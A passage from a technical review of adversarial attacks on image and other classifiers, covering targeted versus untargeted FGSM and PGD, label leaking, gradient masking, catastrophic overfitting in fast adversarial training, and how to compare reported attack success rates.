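### What a chosen label cost

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then ran targeted attacks on the most robust network for each dataset and size. They targeted every class in turn, averaged the success rates over all the targets, and also picked out the hardest one. The table gives the ratio of targeted to untargeted MSE at 90% success, with the ratio of lengths in brackets.

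| Dataset | Target | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Average | 3.82 (2.0) | 3.32 (1.8) | 2.17 (1.5) | 2.25 (1.5) |
| VegSeed | Hardest | 6.25 (2.5) | 4.50 (2.1) | 2.97 (1.7) | 3.15 (1.8) |
| Food-30 | Average | 3.56 (1.9) | 3.17 (1.8) | 2.92 (1.7) | 2.63 (1.6) |
| Food-30 | Hardest | 5.46 (2.3) | 5.00 (2.2) | 4.15 (2.0) | 4.41 (2.1) |
| ResynthDB | Average | 3.46 (1.9) | 2.27 (1.5) | 2.52 (1.6) | 3.90 (2.0) |
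| ResynthDB | Hardest | 6.46 (2.5) | 3.41 (1.8) | 3.71 (1.9) | 6.48 (2.5) |

Reaching an average target class required a perturbation 1.5 to 2.0 times as long as an untargeted attack's, and reaching the hardest required one 1.7 to 2.5 times as long. The ratios weren't consistently higher for datasets with more classes. No target class was practically unreachable from any original class.

These ratios compare the distances needed for 90% success, so they depend heavily on the harder images and targets. They don't give the ratio for a typical image. The two searches also differed slightly, because the researchers tuned the step size for the untargeted attack but fixed it for the targeted one.

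Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that choosing the label tends to have less effect on the required perturbation as images get larger. They base this partly on the absolute difference between the two MSEs, which fell on every dataset. But that difference would fall even if targeted attacks always needed three times the MSE of untargeted ones, because the untargeted MSE falls. The ratios are a better test, and they support the conclusion on Food-30 and VegSeed, although most of the drop on VegSeed comes before 256 pixels. On ResynthDB, the ratio falls and then rises above its starting value. The researchers attribute this to numerical noise in very small perturbations, but the most robust network also changed twice on this dataset, so the four columns describe three different classifiers.

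### A theorem about large inputs

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the relative added difficulty of choosing the target shrinks to zero as the number of input values per image, n, grows. They treat each image as a point in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and extend an argument that Shafahi and colleagues made for untargeted attacks.

The argument relies on the fact that if a region fills at least half of such a cube, the points more than a distance r from it fill at most e^(−πr²) of the volume, however large n is. For r = 2 that is about four millionths, even though the diagonal of the cube for a 64 × 64 colour image is 111 long. Any class that fills less than half of the cube leaves more than half to the other classes, so almost every point in the cube is close to a point with a different label.

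A single target class usually fills much less than half of the cube, so the proof first enlarges it:

1. Suppose the classifier gives the target label to at least a fraction V₀ of the cube. Extending this region by r₀ = √(ln(1/V₀)/π) in all directions makes it fill at least half.
2. Extending it by a further r leaves at most e^(−πr²) of the cube outside.
3. Suppose the images of the original class are spread out enough that their density never exceeds U. Then at most a share U·e^(−πr²) of them lie outside, and all the others can reach the target within a distance of r + r₀.

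Choosing the target therefore adds r₀ to the distance, and r₀ doesn't depend on n. It is 0.86 for a class that fills a tenth of the cube and only 1.48 for one that fills a thousandth. Since r² equals n times the MSE, the targeted MSE is about

(1 + r₀/√(n × MSE))²

times the untargeted one. (The formula in the paper uses 2r₀, which has the same limit.) With an untargeted MSE of 0.0001 and a V₀ of a tenth, this ratio is 3.1 for 64 × 64 images and 1.3 for 400 × 400 images, and it approaches 1 as n grows.

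The formula compares two guaranteed distances, not the true smallest distances. It also predicts a steady fall in the ratio only if n × MSE keeps growing. On Food-30 this product rose from 3.9 to 27, and the measured ratio fell. On ResynthDB the product stayed between 0.9 and 1.8, because the MSE fell almost as fast as n rose. Even if the theorem applied, there would be little reason to expect a steady fall there.

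The paper's own measurements show that the theorem doesn't apply to real images, because the density assumption fails. Each class was represented by at least 30,000 images, most of them altered copies of the originals, and the volume of a box around them was written as e^(−λn). Averaged over the VegSeed classes, λ was 0.80 for 32 × 32 images and 2.91 for 96 × 96. A class that fits in such a small box must reach a density of at least e^(λn), so U grows exponentially with n, and the theorem gives no guarantee unless the MSE exceeds λ/π. Even for the class with the lowest λ, 0.66, this means an MSE above 0.21, or a typical change of almost half the pixel range. For most networks, the attacks needed less than a thousandth of that MSE.

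The rise in λ may be partly an artefact of having too few images, which can make a box look much thinner than it is in some directions. A 96 × 96 colour image has 27,648 values, only slightly fewer than the number of images per class. But λ at 32 × 32 is less affected, and it is already large enough to make the guarantee meaningless.

The assumption about V₀ is doubtful for a related reason. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier must assign each class a reasonable share of the cube. But if real images occupy almost none of the cube, a classifier can classify them all correctly and still assign nearly all the remaining volume, which is mostly noise, to a few labels. The theorem therefore can't explain the measured ratios. The researchers say the cause could be the geometry, the data or the networks.

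### One step towards a target

All the distances so far come from iterative attacks, which can change direction between steps. A single-step attack moves along one straight line, so its success depends on whether that line passes through the target class.

Carlini and Wagner tested the targeted gradient sign step by searching, for each image, for the smallest ε that produced the target label. They recorded a failure only if no ε did.

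| Data | Easiest target | Average target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| ImageNet (Inception v3) | 100% | 2% | 0% |

These failures came from computing the gradient only once. On ImageNet, recomputing it at each step raised the success rate for an average target from 2% to 99%, with perturbations of about 0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale. The targets were reachable, since the iterative version of the same attack reached an average target at least 99% of the time and the hardest at least 98% of the time. Distance can't explain the failures either, because the search had no limit on step length.

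On MNIST, successful steps were slightly larger for an average target (ε = 0.26) than for the easiest one (ε = 0.22). The 0.26 covers only the 42% of attacks that worked. It leaves out the difficult targets, so it is a poor measure of how much larger a step must be to reach a chosen label.

Few experiments run a one-step attack both targeted and untargeted at the same fixed ε, but Carlini and Wagner's search over ε puts an upper limit on the targeted success rate. Any fixed ε that works for an image would also have counted as a success in their search, so a targeted step with a fixed ε should reach an average ImageNet target at most about 2% of the time. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, untargeted FGSM succeeded roughly 47% of the time on Inception v3 with an ε of only 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. The networks and images weren't identical, but that could hardly explain such a large difference.

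Likewise, a step that aims at a difficult class often leaves the original class but almost never reaches its target. Kurakin and colleagues' least-likely-class step had a success rate of about 60% to 65% on Inception v3, counting any wrong label as a success. Carlini and Wagner, who required the chosen label, found no ε that reached the hardest class for any image.

### Why the step stops short or goes too far

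The one-input classifier with classes A, B and C shows how this can happen without any curvature. Raising x is the only useful move, so the untargeted step, the step towards B and the step towards C all produce the same input. The untargeted attack succeeds at any ε above 1. The attack targeting B succeeds only when ε is between 1 and 3, because a larger step overshoots into C, and the attack targeting C succeeds only when ε is above 3.

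*Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) ran both targeted and untargeted FGSM on trained networks and found targeted success much harder to achieve. It warns that too large a step can carry the image through the target class and out the far side. An untargeted attack usually doesn't have this problem, because the class on the far side is normally wrong too.

With more classes, more of them can end up ahead of the target. While the network is confident in the true class, the gradient of the target's loss depends mostly on the difference between the target's logit and the true class's. A step based on this gradient raises the target's logit relative to the true class's, but it may also raise other logits, and a class that started closer to the lead can take it first. In a nonlinear network, a direction that favours the target at first may also favour another class farther along. An iterative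 attack can correct for both problems because it recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can start lowering the leading class's logit relative to the target's.

Researchers sometimes assume that a single targeted gradient step is too weak. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025), which studies systems that use cameras to map their surroundings, leaves FGSM out of its targeted tests for this reason. Carlini and Wagner's results support that decision, although they attribute the weakness more to the step's direction than to its size.

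### A chosen radio transmitter

Even an iterative attack can push an input out of its class long before it pushes it into a chosen one. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked networks that recognise ten radio transmitters by small imperfections in their signals. They used only untargeted FGSM, but ran PGD both untargeted and targeted.

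The untargeted attack cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2% with a perturbation of −30 decibels, a thousandth of the signal's power. At the same strength, the targeted attack got only 21.3% of the packets labelled as device 7, the chosen transmitter, and that includes packets device 7 really sent. If device 7 sent a tenth of the packets and those kept their label, the attack succeeded on only about 13% of the rest. The share labelled as device 7 rose to 71.6% at −25 decibels, where the perturbation has 1.8 times the amplitude, and to 98.9% at −5 decibels, almost a third of the signal's power.

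These figures are hard to turn into a ratio of distances. Ma and colleagues also report that untargeted PGD caused 96.2% of packets to be misclassified at −54 decibels, slightly more than at −30 decibels, even though they say success rises with perturbation strength. If the figure at −54 decibels is right, the targeted attack needed about 28 times the amplitude to reach 71.6%, far more than in any of the image tests. The results at −30 decibels are easier to trust because they compare both goals at the same strength.

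### How much perturbation an untargeted attack saves

The minimum perturbation is smaller for an untargeted attack than for a targeted one, but the size of the saving varies. On Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' datasets of 10 to 30 classes, an untargeted attack needed between half and two-thirds of the perturbation length required for an average target, so describing this as "far less perturbation" exaggerates the difference. The description is accurate on ImageNet, where the untargeted attack needed a third or less of the Euclidean length. Targeted attacks are also commonly said to succeed less often. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, attribute both differences to the limited space that a single target class offers.

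For a one-step attack, the phrase is misleading because enlarging the perturbation often fails to produce the chosen label at all. The number of steps can matter more than whether the attack is targeted. In Brendel and colleagues' MNIST tests, the smallest successful untargeted FGSM step had a median MSE of 0.042, while Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack reached a chosen digit with 0.0048. The single step was therefore about three times as long, even though any wrong digit counted as success. As in the comparison with DeepFool, a Euclidean measure puts FGSM at a disadvantage. On CIFAR-10 the two attacks needed nearly the same MSE, and on VGG-19 the targeted perturbation was 2.4 times as long as the untargeted step.

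## Adversarially trained networks: when a low success rate misleads

Networks trained on FGSM images resist the attack, but a network can learn to defeat a single gradient step without becoming robust. The attack's success rate is then a poor measure of how fragile the network is.

Kurakin and colleagues ran into this problem in 2016 when they trained Inception v3 on adversarial ImageNet photographs. In each batch of 32, they replaced 16 photographs with adversarial versions made against the network's current weights. They drew a new ε for each image, up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, because a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that ε. The table gives the top-1 accuracy of two networks, each tested with the kind of step used in its training.

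| Step used in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least-likely-class step | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

FGSM made the first network more accurate. The attack's success rate at ε = 8, calculated from the two accuracies as for the MNIST network, would be −16%, so the attack must have corrected many of the network's mistakes.

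### How the perturbation reveals the label

Kurakin and colleagues call this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and they believe that a single step is so simple and predictable that the network learns to recognise the label from it. In the logistic regression on 3s and 7s, for example, the pattern that FGSM adds depends only on the label, so a model that detected the pattern could classify the image without using the digit.

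To test for a leak, the experimenter makes two adversarial versions of an image, one using the true label and one without it. The label has leaked if the network classifies the first version correctly and the second wrongly. Kurakin and colleagues retested an adversarially trained MNIST classifier from Goodfellow and colleagues' work and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 images at ε = 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale. The attack caused far more errors than leaks, so no one had noticed the leaks.

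Kurakin and colleagues advise against testing robustness with any one-step attack that uses the true label. FGSM with the predicted label and the least-likely-class step both avoid label leaking. It also disappears with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied.

Using the predicted label corrects the adversarial accuracy but can't change the attack success rate, because it alters the step only on images the network misclassifies before the attack. The FGSM-trained network misclassified 23.4% of the photographs before the attack, so at least 65.3 points of its 88.7% accuracy at ε = 8 came from photographs it classified correctly both before and after. The success rate was at most 15% with either label. A step towards another class is a better check because it can change the perturbation on every image.

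The choice of label matters more in training. Kurakin and colleagues also compared networks after 90,000 training steps, testing these with FGSM at ε = 8:

| Step used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 37.9% |
| FGSM | 74.9% | 85.3% |
| FGSM with the predicted label | 76.4% | 40.9% |
| Towards a random class | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| Towards the least likely class | 76.3% | 76.2% |
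| Random signs | 76.5% | 35.0% |

Training on FGSM images lost nearly all its benefit without the true label, which suggests that the network relied heavily on leaked labels. Training on steps towards another class worked well without the true label, so Kurakin and colleagues chose the least-likely-class step for their main experiments.

### One step fails and twenty succeed

The main network, trained on least-likely-class steps, looked robust. Its accuracy was 77.6% on clean images and about 74% after a least-likely-class step with an ε of 2 to 16. At ε = 16, the attack's success rate was about 5%, compared with 62% against the ordinary network. Kurakin and colleagues then tested the same kind of network with iterative attacks.

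| Attack on the adversarially trained network | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-likely-class step | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iteration towards the least likely class | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Untargeted iteration | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

At ε = 16, the adversarially trained network correctly classified only 1.5% of photographs after iteration towards the least likely class, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network. Under untargeted iteration, it was 2.7 points less accurate than the ordinary network. Nearly every photograph could still be misclassified after a change within the cap, and training had only stopped the single-step attack from finding that change. Label leaking can't explain the single-step attack's failure, since the least-likely-class step doesn't use the true label.

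### When the slope points the wrong way

The explanation is gradient masking, in which a network's gradient gives an attacker little useful information even though adversarial examples are close by. The gradient can round to zero when the network is very confident, as described earlier, or it can be large but misleading.

Suppose a two-class classifier takes a single number as its input. The table gives the classifier's loss for the true class when an attacker shifts that number. Between shifts of −0.10 and +0.10, the loss follows three straight lines that meet at −0.01 and +0.01.

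| Shift | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0 | +0.01 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

With two classes, the classifier predicts the wrong label once the loss exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. An attacker with an ε of 0.10 can therefore succeed by raising the input by more than about 0.06. But the loss has a small ripple around the original input, where it falls as the input rises. FGSM follows that slope and lowers the input by 0.10, which reduces the loss to 0.10. This makes the classifier more confident in the right answer, and the experimenter records a failed attack.

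An iterative attack that starts at the original input and takes steps of 0.01 fails too, because it stays near the small peak at −0.01. If the attacker first moves the input by 0.05 in a random direction and then takes a gradient step of 0.05, the attack succeeds half the time. A gradient step from +0.05 reaches +0.10, where the classifier gives the wrong label, but a step from −0.05 returns to the original input. An image has thousands of input values, so an iterative attack can usually get around the ripple.

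### Why one-step training produces ripples

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explain in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* how training can create such ripples. One-step adversarial training reduces the loss on images that come from a single gradient step. The network can achieve this by keeping the loss low everywhere within the cap, which would make it robust, or by bending the loss near each image so that the step leads somewhere harmless. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which a system meets its formal objective in a way its designer didn't intend.

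In a later test of the Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained on least-likely-class steps, a single step reached only 7% of the loss that an iterative attack could reach, compared with 19% on an ordinary Inception v3. The average cosine between the one-step and iterative perturbations was 0.02, down from 0.13 on the ordinary network. The gradient hadn't vanished, since its average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary network, but it was a worse guide to which perturbations would most increase the loss.

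Transferred attacks, which need no access to the adversarially trained network, also fooled it more often than attacks that used its own gradient. At ε = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, a least-likely-class step computed on the network itself caused a top-1 error rate of 26.6%, not much above its clean error rate of 22.0%. Steps computed on four other networks caused error rates of 35% to 36%. The adversarially trained network's perturbations had also become less harmful to other networks, so it hadn't just learned to recognise them. Its images caused an error rate of 31.1% on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for images from an ordinary Inception v3.

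As a remedy for testing, Tramèr and colleagues propose a small random step before the gradient is computed:

x' = x + α · sign(random noise),

followed by a gradient sign step of size ε − α from x'. The total change stays within ε and the attack still needs only one gradient. They set α to half of ε and aimed the gradient step at the least likely class. The table compares the top-1 error rates with those from a single full step and from two gradient steps.

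| Network | One step | Random step, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The random step raised the adversarially trained Inception v3's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. It was more effective than two gradient steps on this network, so the gradient at the original image was less useful than a random direction. The random step also strengthened the attack on ordinary networks, which suggests that their loss is also less smooth near the original images.

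Training on this new attack didn't solve the problem. An MNIST network trained on it classified more than 90% of such images correctly but only 18.0% of images from a 20-step PGD attack. Tramèr and colleagues had more success with ensemble adversarial training, which adds images made on other, fixed networks. The network being trained can't weaken those attacks by changing its own loss surface. For Inception v3, the highest error rate from any transferred attack in their tests fell from 40.8% to about 34%, but iterative attacks with full access to the network still worked.

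### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also produce real robustness for a while and then destroy it. Accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to zero during training, while the network continues to resist the one-step attack it trains on. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 (on the 0 to 1 scale, as in the rest of the CIFAR-10 results here) and tested it with 50-step PGD from ten random starting points.

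| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The random start can be anywhere within the cap, and the program clips the total change to ε after the gradient step. Wong and colleagues conclude that one-step training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. Their one-step network did match the 45.80% that earlier researchers had reported for a PGD-trained network, but that network had a different architecture and faced a weaker test. Their own PGD-trained network scored 4.6 points higher than their best one-step network, but took 69 minutes to train instead of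 12.

One suggested explanation for the collapse is a lack of variety in the training perturbations. FGSM from the original image changes each value by ε, −ε or zero, so the network may learn to resist only those changes. Consistent with this, PGD attacks on a collapsed network tended to find perturbations with values in between.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this explanation by forcing every value in PGD's training perturbations to one of the extremes. Training still worked, with 50.64% accuracy under PGD compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety in these values isn't essential.

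They trace the collapse to a loss of local linearity instead. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the cap. It equals 1 if the loss is linear there. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the collapse came around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data):

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
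| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Anyone who used only FGSM to monitor training would have seen robustness double at the moment it disappeared.

On this account, a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. After clipping, a random start followed by a step of 10/255 has the same typical Euclidean length as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. In runs with early stopping, plain FGSM training with a step of 7/255 gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start, while the full step of 8/255 gave 36.35%. This is good evidence that the length of the step matters more than the randomness. It also explains why accuracy under PGD again fell to zero at ε = 10/255, even with a random start.

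Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse even in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small amounts of noise. When they set that filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

To prevent the collapse, GradAlign adds a penalty during training when the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point differ in direction. It worked at every ε tested on CIFAR-10, up to 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone. Two-step PGD training also collapsed at larger values of ε. Plain FGSM training on ImageNet didn't collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

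Other researchers found limits to random starts. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that they help the network recover from a collapse rather than prevent one. In its experiments, FGSM training without random starts stayed robust in the long run if a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. A short training run can therefore make a remedy look more reliable than it is.

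### Explanations and fixes from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers describe similar symptoms but disagree on the cause. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an early sign: shortly before the collapse, the attack lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it, as the shift to −0.10 did in the one-input example. Adding a penalty that discourages this effect prevented the collapse with little extra computation. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that during the collapse the network almost completely loses the features that different classes share.

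*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern in its training data, with the one-step perturbation acting as the trigger. This resembles label leaking, but it fits less well with Tramèr and colleagues' finding that one-step training weakens the perturbations. Kurakin and colleagues' results suggest that both effects can occur. Their network trained on FGSM was much more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean ones, so the perturbation must have contained useful information. The network trained on least-likely-class steps was never more accurate under those steps than on clean examples, as we would expect if the attack had merely become weak.

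Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches during the collapse. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from a running average of their recent values to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but accuracy under PGD fell by about three-quarters. Because the change barely affects the training loss, minimizing that loss creates little pressure to reverse it.

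The running average of the weights stayed robust during the collapse, so Pan uses it as a backup. If accuracy under PGD on a set of validation images falls more than 8 points below its best value, the program replaces the weights with their average. Pan's training method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without this rule and in none of four with it. Pan notes that four successes are too few to rule out a high failure rate. The rule also can't rescue plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts too.

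*SORA* (2026) groups the many other fixes by strategy, such as adding randomness or adapting the step size. Pan gives results for 21 earlier fast and multi-step methods from a benchmark that he helped to create. They include these CIFAR-10 accuracies under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks:

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 37.28% |
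| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% |
| Pan's method with the backup rule | 50.45% |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.33% |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% |

Plain FGSM training doesn't score zero here because the benchmark keeps the weights that did best against PGD during training. The random-start result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 49.62% for a method that adapts the norm used by the training attack, with a noisy start and an extra consistency term. This method takes 1.02 times as long as FGSM training. One-step training can now come close to good multi-step training on CIFAR-10, although FGSM's own success rate could not have shown this.

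### What a one-step test can prove

Each successful FGSM image proves that a wrongly labelled input exists within the cap, regardless of the network's gradients. The attack success rate is therefore a lower limit on the share of correctly classified images that an attacker could cause the network to misclassify. A success rate of 67%, as on the MNIST network at ε = 0.25, proves serious weakness even though a stronger attack might do better.

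A low success rate is only weak evidence that a network is robust. The attack may fail because the decision boundary is out of reach, but it may also fail because the gradient points the wrong way or has rounded to zero, or because the perturbation reveals the label. The network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on least-likely-class steps had an accuracy of 73.9% under a one-step attack and 1.5% under an iterative attack, both at ε = 16. Both figures are valid upper limits on its robustness, but only the iterative result shows that it had almost none.

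The obvious next test is an iterative attack with enough steps. Wong and colleagues found that a five-step PGD attack on one training batch was enough to detect a collapse. In Pan's experiment, which used steps of 2/255, three steps were not enough. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD broke the network. Three steps of that size can change a pixel by at most 6/255, less than the cap of 8/255, and the loss near the image was also misleading. Wong and colleagues' final tests, with 50 steps and ten random starts, are much less likely to give misleading results.

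Even long gradient-based attacks can fail if the gradients are uninformative. Tramèr and colleagues therefore recommend also testing with adversarial images made on other networks. Testing with an attack that uses no gradients also helps. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) found that when researchers used PGD accuracy to monitor one-step training, networks often learned to mask their gradients and had no robustness against gradient-free attacks.

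AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced, combines several of these checks. It runs two versions of Auto-PGD, one of them targeted. It also runs FAB, a targeted attack that looks for a small perturbation, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Auto-PGD sets its step size automatically, which removes one common reason an attack is too weak. On Pan's networks, FAB and Square Attack succeeded on almost no images where both Auto-PGD attacks had failed, which suggests that the networks' gradients were informative.

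AutoAttack still gives only an upper limit on robustness. Formal verification can give an exact answer by proving that no perturbation within the cap changes the label. Wong and colleagues used it on a small MNIST network trained with one-step attacks from random starts. At ε = 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale, accuracy under PGD was 97.53%, and verification confirmed 96.8%, about the same as for a PGD-trained network, so one-step training produced real robustness in this case. At ε = 0.3, verification would have taken too long, as it would have for networks trained on larger datasets.

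## Success rates across architectures, datasets and kinds of data

In published tests, FGSM fools anywhere from a few per cent of inputs to nearly all of them. These rates depend on the test as well as the classifier, so two rates can look alike or far apart only because researchers set the perturbation size ε or counted errors differently.

### Putting two results on a common footing

Inkawhich's MNIST tutorial and Baviskar's *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) both test a step of ε = 0.05. After the step, the MNIST network misclassified 3.7% of its inputs, while Baviskar's small neural network, which predicts whether a borrower will default, misclassified 24.4%. The credit model therefore looks more than six times as fragile.

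Much of that gap existed before the attack, because the credit model already misclassified 18.7% of clean records. The two values of ε also have different units. Baviskar standardises each numeric field by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so 0.05 means a twentieth of a standard deviation. If incomes had a standard deviation of $40,000, the attacker could change one by $2,000. MNIST pixels have a standard deviation of 0.3081 on the 0 to 1 scale, so a change of 0.05 on that scale is about a sixth of a standard deviation.

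| | Credit model | MNIST network |
|---|---|---|
| Published ε | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ε in standard deviations | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Error rate before the step | 18.7% | 1.3% |
| Error rate after the step | 24.4% | 3.7% |
| Attack success rate | 7.0% | 2.5% |

By this measure, the credit model lost nearly three times as large a share of its correct answers as the MNIST model did, with a step less than a third as large. The conversion is rough because the MNIST standard deviation covers all pixels together, while each credit field has its own. The credit result also needs some caution because Baviskar doesn't name the dataset, and one of the paper's references has a placeholder where its number should be.

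Researchers sometimes convert ε incorrectly. Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, give their three step sizes as 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 and equate them with 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. But 0.04 is 10.2/255, so if their code used 0.04, the step size was over a quarter larger than 8/255.

### Which errors count

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, count an attack as successful when a correct prediction becomes wrong, which matches the attack success rate used here. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, report a "fooling rate" instead, which counts any changed prediction. For a two-class model with clean accuracy a, success rate s and a share r of initial mistakes that the attack corrects,

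fooling rate = a × s + (1 − a) × r.

When a classifier's clean accuracy is 80% and an attack's success rate is 50%, the fooling rate is 40% if the attack corrects none of the classifier's mistakes and 50% if it corrects half of them.

The correction rate r can be substantial when an attacker uses the model's prediction instead of the true label. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide figures for estimating it in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*. They ran 100-step PGD against CLIP on Caltech101, a set of object photographs. Accuracy fell to 0.04% with true labels and to 1.66% with predicted labels. The two attacks treat correctly classified images in the same way, so the extra 1.6 points must come from images that CLIP originally got wrong. CLIP's transformer versions misclassify 6% to 7% of this dataset, so the attack with predicted labels corrected about a quarter of the mistakes.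 With the margin loss, it corrected more than 40% of them.

An attack's success rate can also fall because the classifier gets worse on clean images. *AGFT* (2026), a paper about making CLIP more robust through further training, compares several learning rates for an earlier method called PMG-AFT. From the lowest learning rate to the highest, accuracy under attack rose from 40.86% to 42.04%, while clean accuracy fell from 59.77% to 55.11%. Assuming the attack never turned a wrong prediction into a correct one, its success rate fell from 31.6% to 23.7%. Most of this apparent gain in robustness came from the drop in clean accuracy, so a success rate needs to be reported with clean accuracy.

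The baseline success rate depends on the number of classes. An attack that destroyed the input and left the classifier guessing would succeed about half the time with two classes and 99.9% of the time with 1,000. ImageNet results also depend on whether a paper reports top-1 or top-5 error, which differed widely for FGSM on Inception v3.

Clipping matters less, but it weakens attacks on MNIST more than attacks on standardised sensor readings, which have no fixed range unless the experimenter sets one.

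### Eighteen ImageNet networks

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) made the broadest early comparison of architectures. They attacked 18 convolutional networks, whose clean accuracy ranged from 41.5% for a tiny MobileNet to 82.7% for NASNet, which a search algorithm had designed. They used the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs for every network, but excluded those that the network misclassified before the attack, because counting them would have inflated the success rates for weak networks.

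The untargeted success rate rose with ε. When the one-step attack aimed at a random class, it succeeded less than 3% of the time in every setting, and less often at larger ε, which fits the idea that a long step can carry an image past its target. The low targeted success rate extends Carlini and Wagner's finding about targeted steps on Inception v3 to a range of networks. Ten smaller steps gave a high targeted success rate on all 18 networks.

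Su and colleagues compared the networks' robustness by the smallest perturbation that iterative attacks needed to fool them, rather than by the FGSM success rate. Smaller perturbations were generally enough to fool the more accurate networks. The perturbation needed fell linearly with the logarithm of the clean error rate, so each halving of the error rate reduced it by about the same amount.

Accuracy didn't fully explain robustness. One small MobileNet classified only 59.1% of images correctly but was still among the most fragile networks. Networks from the same family, such as the VGG networks or the ResNets, had similar robustness, and within several families the deeper versions were slightly more robust when the perturbation's max norm was capped. Su and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than size.

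That conclusion is reasonable for the networks tested, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture. The networks were also trained differently and took images of different sizes, and image size alone can change the perturbation needed per pixel. The fragile MobileNet took 160 × 160 pixel images, which were smaller than those most of the other networks took.

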